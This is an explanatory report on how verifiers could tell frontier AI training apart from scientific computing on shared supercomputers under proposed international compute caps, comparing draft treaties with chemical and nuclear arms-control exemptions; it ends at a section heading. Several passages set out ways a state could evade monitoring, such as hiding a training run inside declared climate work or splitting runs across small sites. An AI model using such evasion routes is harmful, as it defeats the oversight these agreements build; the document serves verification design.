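# Telling frontier AI training apart from scientific computing on shared supercomputers

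## Shared supercomputers and the limits proposed for AI training

A supercomputer is a machine that governments and universities use for calculations too large for ordinary computers, such as simulating a century of climate or the plasma inside a fusion reactor. Most of the fastest ones now rely on graphics processing units (GPUs) for their speed, and AI companies train their models on the same kind of chip. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would forbid or restrict the largest AI training runs. Any such agreement would need an exemption that lets scientific computing continue on the restricted hardware. Whether that exemption is safe depends on how well an outsider can tell scientific computing from AI training.

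### Nodes, jobs and owners

A supercomputer consists of hundreds or thousands of separate computers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. Each node has ordinary processors, its own memory and, in most recent machines, several accelerators. An accelerator is a chip, usually a GPU, that does many arithmetic operations in parallel. The network must be fast because a simulation spread across 2,000 nodes can run no faster than the nodes can exchange results.

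Many projects share the machine. To run a program, a researcher submits a job, which is a short script that names the program, a number of nodes and a time limit. A program called the scheduler keeps the jobs in a queue, starts each one when enough nodes are free, and stops it if it exceeds its time limit. The machine may run a hundred jobs at once for different users. The computing center knows who submitted each job, how many nodes it used and for how long. The scheduler does not need information about what a program computes, and it starts a language-model training run in exactly the same way as a hurricane simulation.

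Governments own most of the large shared supercomputers. The US Department of Energy has Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Aurora at Argonne near Chicago, and, at Lawrence Livermore in California, El Capitan, which is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body of the EU and its member states, pays for machines such as JUPITER in Germany, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Switzerland runs Alps in Lugano, Britain has Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, and Japan's research institute RIKEN operates Fugaku, which has no GPUs. China has a network of national centers and publishes little about its newest systems.

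Scientific computing and AI training use the same chips partly by accident. GPUs were first made to draw video-game scenes, which requires doing the same short calculation for millions of pixels at once. Simulating air on a grid or atoms in a box requires similar calculations, so physicists began moving their codes to GPUs after NVIDIA released tools for general-purpose GPU programming in 2007. They also switched because a GPU does far more arithmetic per watt than an ordinary processor. In 2012, Oak Ridge opened Titan, a supercomputer with more than 18,000 GPUs. That same year, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming GPUs, and AI research moved to the same chips. AI companies now buy far more GPUs than laboratories do, so manufacturers design for AI first and laboratories mostly buy what is available.

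### What a training run computes

A language model is a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, which a program combines with an input text to predict what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step, often hundreds of thousands of times:

1. In the forward pass, the program feeds a batch of text through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights and hands the result to the next, and the last layer produces a prediction for every token. The program then measures how wrong the predictions were.
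2. In the backward pass, it works back from the last layer to the first and calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would have made the error larger or smaller, and by how much.
3. In the weight update, it shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The size of a run follows from this. FLOP is the count of arithmetic operations, and FLOP/s is the number per second. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice that, because each layer needs two results: how the error depends on its weights, and how it depends on its inputs, which the layer before needs in turn. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

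training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule holds for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for those one counts only the active parameters. The rule also leaves out some smaller amounts of computation that grow with the length of the text.

Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰, FLOP. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format described below. At 40% of that peak, a single H100 would finish in three and a half days. If the model and the text were both a hundred times larger, training would take ten thousand times as much computation, and the same chip would need 96 years. Ten thousand chips could still do it in three and a half days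 if the network kept them all supplied with data, which is why large training runs need machines that look so much like supercomputers.

Inference is the use of a finished model. It needs only the forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and doesn't change the weights. Serving a popular model to millions of people can occupy as many chips as training it did, so a limit on training has to distinguish the two. Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, has made this harder. The model writes many attempted answers and a program scores them before the weights change, so much of the chip time goes to inference. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrate on pre-training, the long first phase, but accept that agreements may later have to cover inference and the phases after pre-training too.

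### A climate step and a training step

Scientific programs have traditionally stored each number in more bits than AI programs do. FP64 uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits, FP16 uses 16 bits and keeps about three, and FP8 uses 8 bits and keeps little more than one. Pi is stored as 3.141592653589793 in FP64, 3.140625 in FP16, and 3.25 in one common version of FP8. Shorter numbers take less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them in the same time. An H100's peak speed in FP16 is roughly fifteen times its peak in FP64.

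A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and assigns each node a patch of them. Each time step covers perhaps ten minutes of simulated time. In that step, the program computes how air, heat and moisture move between neighboring boxes, along with radiation and clouds for each column of air. Nodes exchange values mainly along the edges of their patches. Simulating a century this way takes more than five million steps, each starting from the result of the last. Rounding errors that always go in the same direction can slowly create or destroy heat in the simulation, which is the usual argument for using FP64.

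In a training step, each group of accelerators works on a different batch of text and computes corrections to the weights. All the groups must average their corrections before any group can update its weights, so data travels across the whole machine and not just between neighbors. Most of the arithmetic is multiplication of large matrices (tables of numbers). Precision matters less because the corrections come from a sample of text and are already noisy, so training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

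From the outside, frontier AI training and scientific computing look much alike. Both keep thousands of accelerators busy for weeks in a regular pattern, and both periodically write very large files so that a crash does not lose the work. The differences an inspector could in principle look for are also matters of common practice more than necessity. Some climate codes already run in lower precision, software can build 64-bit results out of low-precision operations, and more and more scientific jobs include a neural network.

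### Why agreements count operations

Governments worry about what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. No one can yet measure these capabilities reliably. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might let a project proceed once an international body had approved its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. They use a cap on training computation instead, because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to support that rule.

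Computation has practical advantages as a stand-in. Frontier models need enormous amounts of it, and according to the Board's figures, the amount per model has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large computing sites are hard to hide. Governments can withhold chips, which they cannot do with algorithms, and auditors can measure computing capacity in agreed units. Chip supply is also concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

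The number of training operations is still a loose proxy for a model's ability. Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap lets through more capable models every year. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a run stayed under a cap does not show whether the cap was set at the right level, which would take a separate analysis.

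Shared supercomputers also make a cap on AI training harder to verify, because they run scientific computing that the cap doesn't cover. A laboratory could use 10²⁵ FLOP to simulate ocean currents without breaking the agreement, but training a language model with the same amount could break it. The verifier therefore has to find out what the chips were computing, which can't be determined from the number of operations alone.

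Scher and Thiergart divide the task into three stages: finding the chips, setting aside sites that could not support a large training run, and checking that the remaining sites are not conducting one. A university cluster with a few dozen GPUs may drop out at the second stage, but a national machine with thousands of accelerators will remain, whatever its owner uses it for. For such sites, they describe a check called compute accounting. The site keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks the register's accuracy, partly by re-running pieces of the recorded work. The site then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly, into confirming that declared uses comply and ruling out undeclared ones.

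How well this would work against a determined state is uncertain. The UN Board says a verifier could check, now or soon, how computing is split between training and inference. But Scher and Thiergart expect that when a government is trying to deceive, it will be difficult to distinguish workloads using outside measurements such as power consumption. They say temporary access to the code would help, and they would use physical inspections to compensate for immature technology. Both works focus mainly on AI developers. Unlike an AI company, a science center has hundreds of unrelated users, many of whom write their own programs.

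### The political position in late 2026

No international limit on AI training is in force. Much of the pressure to slow or limit it comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which the signatories believe the world now lacks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable and outlined legislation to slow development instead. Governments have agreed to less than these proposals seek.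 The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On November 19, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that Washington would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

### Two ways for an exemption to fail

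An exemption that is too narrow can stop harmless science. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Apart from the word "AI", that definition also fits a big climate project. An inspector who saw only the number of chips and how long they ran would have grounds to halt the project, and even a false alarm that was later cleared up could make a research group lose its turn on the machine. Hardware controls have already had similar side effects. Baker and colleagues observe that US export restrictions on high-end chips affect benign uses as well as the military ones they target. The usual remedy is a size cut-off. The UN Board would at first require reporting only for large training runs, to spare smaller users, and Baker and colleagues also leave smaller activities alone.

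An exemption can also be so wide that it lets a laboratory hide a prohibited run. Suppose a laboratory declares all of its 10,000 H100s for climate research but secretly uses a fifth of the chip time to train a language model. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the training would use about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. That is about 200,000 times the small example above and close to outside analysts' estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The laboratory would still produce real climate science with the other four fifths of the chip time, and would have papers to show a visitor.

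A size cut-off does not remove this danger, because a state can divide the work among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that better distributed training methods could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each jointly carry out one large run, and they conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. Lowering the cut-off brings more university machines and more harmless jobs under inspection.

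## How draft agreements define permitted computing

An agreement could exempt scientific computing based on its size, the facility, the user, the stated purpose, or the kind of model. Each choice protects different people and gives governments a different way to cheat. The published drafts combine several of these criteria.

### Five grounds for an exemption

A facility exemption would list sites, such as national laboratories and university computing centers, and exempt all computing there from inspection. It is the easiest kind of exemption to administer, because inspectors need only a list of addresses and a center's users never have to explain their work to a foreign official. But it would also protect the laboratory in the earlier example, which hides a language model behind its climate research. The listed sites would become the best places to hide a training run once governments knew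 that inspectors skipped them.

An exemption for users would apply on any machine a researcher used, which suits scientists who use several in a year. The weakness is that an affiliation is easy to grant. A government could appoint a company's engineers as visiting professors, and many honest projects already have both university and company members.

Exempting work by its purpose comes closest to what most governments want to protect, since the agreement can name climate research or drug discovery. But the person who wants the exemption also states the purpose, and one run can serve two purposes. A chemistry group might train a language model to read research papers and end up with a model that also writes software.

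An exemption by size depends on the number of operations in a run, which a developer can estimate beforehand and a regulator can verify afterward, according to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Frontier training also costs millions of dollars, so a limit can target it without burdening academic institutions and individual researchers. Split runs and better algorithms weaken such a limit, as described earlier.

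The last option is to exempt certain kinds of model. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that the physicist Anthony Aguirre has since revised, proposes its strictest rules for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, and lighter rules for systems that are weak, narrow or passive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, counts as highly capable but not general. This approach corresponds to the danger more closely than a count of operations does. However, no one can test how general a model is until it exists, and a narrow model can be dangerous too. Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive.

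### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft comes from Aaron Scher and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, who published it in November 2025 and later revised it. It is a proposed treaty between the United States and China that other countries could join, and a Coalition Technical Body would run it. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

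The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search and learning methods. It describes parameters, such as weights, as specifying how information moves through a neural network. The definition covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings that update parameters. It excludes inference and ordinary simulation.

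Under the draft, a developer counts FLOP as the higher of two figures, the raw number of operations in whatever format the chips used and the equivalent number in FP16. This matters most for low precision. If a run takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations in FP8, and two FP8 operations are treated as one FP16 operation, the FP16 equivalent is only 10²⁴. The draft uses the higher, raw figure, so a developer can't halve the count by switching to shorter numbers. The count is less clear for longer formats, because the definition doesn't say how to convert them. The draft's formula for hardware capacity scales with the number of bits, which would make one 32-bit operation equal to two in FP16. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an older text, defined FLOP as 32-bit operations, although large models were already being trained mostly in 16 bits.

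Three limits then apply to training:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the government must report the run in advance and give the Technical Body access to all the training code and data. US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training. For models that existed before the agreement, it prohibits further training above 10²³ FLOP.

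Developers had already trained models using more computation than the top limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the drafters' count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The draft regulates any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares it to what a well-funded university lab owns. The draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered clusters. That would include even Fugaku, which has no GPUs, because the draft's definition of an AI chip includes hardware that its owner could effectively repurpose for AI.

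The drafters chose 16 chips to match the training limits. Sixteen H100s running in FP8 at half of peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so cheating on an unmonitored cluster would be slow. A laboratory with 10,000 H100s running in FP16 at 40% of peak would pass the same two limits in 42 minutes and just under three days.

The draft sets no limit on the size of physics simulations, but almost all of them would run on chips that the agreement covers. The owner must keep those chips at a declared site, accept continuous verification there, and give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. If the verifiers can't get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, the site must switch them off. In practice, a center's freedom to run simulations depends on whether it can show that they are simulations. The Technical Body could make this easier by restricting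 the chips' numerical precision, and it could use less intrusive checks at sensitive sites.

Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Its second paragraph permits and encourages research on specific applications, including climate modeling, materials science and drug discovery, but this lifts only the restrictions on research. The training limits in Article IV still apply. A group may study neural climate models freely, but it needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors to train one with 10²³ FLOP, and it may not train one with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at all. The list of approved methods could be a further obstacle, since scientific models often have unusual designs built around meshes, spheres or molecules.

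Article IV.4 lets the Technical Body authorize carveouts from the limits for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and for anything else its Director-General considers safe. A carveout can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight, or give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval. The United States and China can each veto a carveout. Climate and materials science are not listed, so carveouts for them would depend on the Director-General's judgment. The article sets no criteria or deadline for that decision. Some scientific models would already need a carveout. EvolutionaryScale, for example, used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a protein model it released in 2024.

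### Limits on runs and limits on machines

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that only four set numerical limits. The four are the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, *A Narrow Path* (a plan by Andrea Miotti and others), and the framework in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The table below gives their figures, with speeds converted to H100-equivalents.

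| Draft | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training monitored or licensed above (FLOP) | Machines monitored or licensed above (FLOP/s) | Speed prohibited above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ (about 1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ (about 100,000 H100s) |

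The drafts differ in meaning more than the table shows. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial ceiling, but they also write that crossing such a figure would trigger higher scrutiny, which is milder than a ban. The 10²⁰ FLOP/s cap in *Keep the Future Human* applies to how fast a finished AI system runs, so it would not stop a laboratory from owning a faster machine for simulations.

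A limit on total FLOP applies only to training runs, so scientific work such as a climate simulation can never break it. But the computer running the simulation can easily exceed a limit on FLOP/s, which applies to the machine and which an inspector can check by counting chips.

Older proposals varied just as widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed several whose thresholds for regulating a model ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. These were generally lower than the thresholds in legislation.

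### The case for low limits and for high ones

MIRI's drafters set the prohibition below the level at which they expect danger, because a model's abilities are hard to predict and they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP designed for the algorithms of mid-2025 would have had to fall to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP by December 2026 to stop models of the same ability.

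Low limits on training would also hinder science less than one might expect. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as many operations as GPT-4, according to *Keep the Future Human*. That is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a fiftieth of MIRI's monitoring limit. *Taking control* (2023) similarly defended a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as far above what the vast majority of AI development needs.

The hardware rule is the larger burden, and it has to be strict if the training limit is low. Suppose an agreement prohibited training above 10²⁴ FLOP but only monitored machines above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A cluster just under that size, with about 1,000 H100s, could finish a prohibited run in a month without being subject to inspection. MIRI's 16-chip rule closes this gap, but it also covers almost every shared scientific machine that has accelerators.

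If an agreement set high limits on training compute, inspectors could leave most shared supercomputers alone. At 40% of peak performance, a university cluster of 100 H100s would need eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and a national machine with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. An inspector could rule out a prohibited run on either by counting the chips, without asking scientists what they were computing.

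High limits are also easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. At a tenth of that size, the coolers look like those on a hospital or a hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. In one test, software that searches satellite images for data centers missed only centers below 10 megawatts, the smallest of which was a university cluster. A 16-chip rule might therefore mostly burden universities that declare their machines honestly, while a determined government could hide many clusters of that size. MIRI's drafters acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

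But high limits would do little about the laboratory that hides a language model among its climate simulations. Its 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year is 25 times MIRI's prohibition limit, yet under either draft with a 10²⁷ limit, the laboratory would have broken only a reporting or licensing rule. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then in a little over three years a run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP will match what 10²⁷ FLOP can produce today.

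An agreement could start with high limits and lower them as algorithms improve. Miotti proposed a review conference at least once a year, and Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who would revise limits as often as every couple of months. This would make planning harder for computing centers, because a supercomputer typically runs for five years or more. A machine that is exempt when a university orders it could come under inspection before the university replaces it.

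### Exemptions in ordinary law

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines a compute threshold with exemptions by purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A separate provision exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market.

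The EU's research exclusions make sense in a law about products, because they end when a company turns a research model into a commercial service, and the authorities can act then. That would be too late under an agreement that prohibits training, because the training is itself the violation. If such an agreement used the EU's wording, a laboratory could train a frontier model, call the work research and stay exempt until it offered the model to someone, even though it already had the weights.

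The United States applied a stricter reporting rule to some biological models than to other AI models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The lower threshold reflected a worry that a narrow biological model might help someone design a pathogen even if it could do nothing else. An agreement that exempted all "scientific" models would leave such models uncovered. Developers could also have avoided the order's lower threshold by adding enough ordinary text that sequences no longer made up most of the training data.

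The order also had a hardware rule, which applied to a single data center with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, and internal networking above 100 gigabits per second. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* observes that a developer might avoid such a rule by spreading training over several sites.

### Four test cases

A physics solver that uses no machine learning is the easiest case. It solves fixed equations step by step through time and never adjusts a neural network's weights, so it isn't a training run under the MIRI draft. The computing center would still have to show that it was running a simulation.

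Weather data assimilation is harder to classify. Before a weather service can make a forecast, it has to estimate the current state of the atmosphere from scattered observations and its previous forecast. One widely used method, 4D-Var, looks for the starting state x that minimizes a cost J:

J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x)))ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x)))

Here x_b is the state according to the previous forecast, and yᵢ are the observations at time i. The weather model Mᵢ carries x forward to that time, and Hᵢ converts the result into what the instruments should have measured. B and Rᵢ describe the likely size of the errors in the forecast and the observations. The cost function increases as x moves away from the previous forecast or fits the observations less closely.

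To reduce J, the program runs the weather model forward. It then runs a companion program, the adjoint, backward to calculate how each number in x affects J, and adjusts x accordingly. Mathematically, this is very close to the forward pass, backward pass and weight update of AI training. Researchers can also let the program adjust coefficients inside the weather model, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain.

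Whether adjusting a forecasting system's rain coefficient counts as training depends on the MIRI draft's parenthesis about neural networks. The coefficient has nothing to do with a neural network, so on a plain reading it isn't one of "an AI's parameters". Without the parenthesis, the answer would be doubtful, because the draft's definition of AI includes systems that can learn from experience and improve. That could describe a forecasting system that corrects itself with new observations every few hours. The drafters admit that the definition may be too broad. One of Miotti's several alternative definitions of AI covers machines that take in data about an environment, automatically build a model from it and produce predictions, which is roughly what a weather service does.

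A clearer rule would not count estimating a physical state, or a coefficient with a declared physical meaning, as training. Someone could try to abuse the rule by describing a network's weights as physical coefficients. An inspector with access to the code would have a good chance of noticing, because a weather model has perhaps a few hundred adjustable coefficients, while a large language model has billions of weights.

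Training a neural weather model clearly counts as a training run. The model learns from decades of past weather to predict the next few hours, then repeats that step to produce a longer forecast. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, its 2023 weather model, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's AI chips, each with a peak of 275 trillion operations per second. At 40% of peak, that comes to about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under MIRI's monitoring limit. If the developer doubled the number of parameters and trained on the same data, the run would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, even though the draft encourages climate modeling.

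Other rules treat the same model differently. It falls far below the limits in Executive Order 14110. In the EU, it would lose the research exclusion once a weather service used it for public forecasts, though the AI Act would probably impose few requirements on it. *Keep the Future Human* would let a developer train a narrow system like this without prior approval, but it also counts the operations used to prepare the training data, which could include those from a large simulation.

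Training the small language model from the earlier example took 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is below every training limit in these drafts, including the 10²¹ FLOP limit in Miotti's. An exemption based on size would therefore cover it, but an exemption for climate or materials research would not.

Under the MIRI draft, however, training this small model might violate the agreement. Article VIII restricts research, at any scale, into training methods that would greatly reduce the operations needed for general-purpose AI. A reason for covering even small experiments comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), which estimated what share of past improvements in AI algorithms researchers could have developed under various limits on operations or hardware, and concluded that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. A student may train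 the model as a class exercise, but using it to test a method that needs far fewer operations could be prohibited research. Both runs might use the same chips for the same number of hours, so an inspector would have to read the code or ask the student to tell them apart.

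## Research and small-quantity exemptions in arms control treaties

Several treaties restrict materials that scientists also need, such as nerve agents, plutonium and ozone-depleting solvents. Negotiators had to settle how much a laboratory could keep, what it had to report and who could check. Some of the exemptions have worked for decades, but others helped hide a weapons program or left inspectors unable to tell which countries qualified.

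### Nerve agents by the gram

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but allows small amounts of the chemicals in them. The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, a list that includes sarin, VX and the mustard agents. Armies use these chemicals to test gas masks and antidotes, and doctors have treated cancer with one of the nitrogen mustards. Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex sets the permitted quantities (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*).

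Under paragraph 2, a state may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, where "protective" means defense against chemical weapons. It may never hold more than 1 tonne of them in total for these purposes, or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year. A site's duties depend on how much it makes and why:

| Production at one site | Purpose | Sites allowed | Main duties |
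|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 100 g a year (paragraph 12) | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | No limit | No declaration or inspection |
| 100 g to 10 kg a year (paragraph 11) | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | No limit | State approval, declarations, inspection |
| Up to 10 kg a year (paragraph 10) | Protective | One | As above, plus a report of production methods |
| Larger amounts within the 1-tonne ceiling (paragraphs 8 and 9) | Any of the four | One, the "single small-scale facility" | As above, plus an equipment inventory, diagrams and limits on vessel size |

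Once a laboratory passes 100 g, its government must describe it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. For a new facility, the description is due at least 180 days before work starts. The government then reports every year on what the facility made, used, stored and transferred, and forecasts what the facility will make in the coming year and for what purpose. Inspectors visit the site and monitor it with instruments. At the 10 kg facilities, they also check whether the quantities fit the declared purpose.

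The convention also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 liters, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 liters may not exceed 500 liters. Production lines may not be set up for continuous operation. These rules restrict how fast the site could produce nerve agent if its operator cheated.

The 100 g exemption does not cover protective work. A defense laboratory that wants to make 5 g of sarin to test a gas mask must do so at one of two declared sites, while a university could make the same amount for medical research without declaring it. The negotiators evidently thought that work so close to weapons should be visible even when the quantities are small.

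The exemption has a gap because nothing limits the number of small laboratories. Ten thousand of them making 99 g each would produce 990 kg a year, just under the national ceiling, and the OPCW would receive no declarations. The gap probably matters little for nerve agents, which few laboratories can make safely. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site instructs American facilities to count all Schedule 1 chemicals together toward the 100 g, so a single site can't avoid declaration by splitting its production among several chemicals.

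Governments can extend the list without renegotiating the quantities. In 2019 they agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents, a year after one was used to poison a former Russian spy in England. Under OPCW guidance (2020), the existing declaration rules in Part VI apply to the newly listed chemicals.

### One kilogram for a whole country

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are accounting rules and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The model for safeguards agreements is a 1970s IAEA document, *The Structure and Content of Agreements* (INFCIRC/153). Paragraph 36 requires the agency to exempt some nuclear material if a state asks. This includes gram quantities of fissionable material in measuring instruments and plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope that powers spacecraft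 and gives off too much heat to be practical in a bomb.

Paragraph 37 adds a general allowance, again on request. The exempted material in a state may never exceed:

- 1 kg of plutonium and enriched uranium combined;
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium and of depleted uranium above 0.5% enrichment;
- 20 tonnes of more depleted uranium;
- 20 tonnes of thorium.

Plutonium counts toward the 1 kg at its full weight. Uranium counts for less the further it is from weapons grade. If e is the enrichment, meaning the fraction of the uranium that is the fissile isotope uranium-235, then:

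counted weight = weight × e, if e is 0.2 or more

counted weight = weight × 5e², if e is below 0.2

The 1 kg allowance therefore covers 1.1 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment, 5 kg at 20%, or 80 kg at the 5% typical of reactor fuel. A bomb core needs around 7 to 10 kg of plutonium or 15 to 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, according to China Daily (2004), so the exempted material is well short of what a weapon requires. The allowance applies to the whole country, so a state cannot increase it by dividing material among many laboratories. Under paragraph 38, safeguards apply again if someone processes or stores exempted material together with safeguarded material.

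Above the allowance, inspection increases more slowly than the quantity of material. The agency measures material in effective kilograms, another unit that weights uranium by enrichment. A site with 5 effective kilograms or less gets at most one routine inspection a year (paragraph 79). For larger plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, paragraph 80 limits routine inspection to 30√E person-days a year, where E is the plant's inventory or yearly throughput, whichever is greater. The limit never falls below 450 person-days. A plant with 900 effective kilograms can receive up to 900 person-days a year, and one with 3,600 up to 1,800. These limits are meant to protect operators from excessive visits.

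Paragraph 92 of the agreement also covers split shipments. A state must notify the agency before it exports more than 1 effective kilogram, whether in one shipment or in several smaller ones to the same country within three months.

### Small quantities protocols

In 1974 the IAEA created a much broader exemption, the small quantities protocol, for states with little or no nuclear material. Its original text, in the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement*, suspended most of the detailed safeguards rules for any state that stayed below the paragraph 37 limits and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. Such a state did not have to give the agency an initial report of its nuclear material, and the agency could not send inspectors. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the agency therefore could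 not verify that a state qualified. The agency agreed to the protocol unless it already had information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility.

The problem became acute in June 2005, when Saudi Arabia sought a protocol and resisted Western pressure to accept some monitoring. According to Fox News' *IAEA Exempts Saudis From Nuke Inspections*, few were concerned that the Saudis were building a bomb, and the agency's Board had to approve the request despite its misgivings. An agency spokesman quoted by PBS (2005) said the protocol dated from a time when the risks now known did not exist.

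On September 20, 2005, the IAEA's Board of Governors kept the small quantities protocol but revised it. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) lists three changes: states with an existing or planned nuclear facility no longer qualify, all others must report their nuclear material at the start, and inspectors may visit. A state must also now notify the agency as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Under the 1974 text, it had to give notice six months before bringing nuclear material into the facility.

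But the new text did not replace the protocols already in force, which the IAEA counted at 76. Each is an agreement with one state, which must consent to any change. The IAEA reported that Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol only in 2024. Another 13 states still had the original version in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency no longer draws any conclusion about whether those states' nuclear material is in peaceful use. More than 20 years after the Board's decision, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) was still urging the remaining states to update their protocols.

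### South Korea's 200 milligrams

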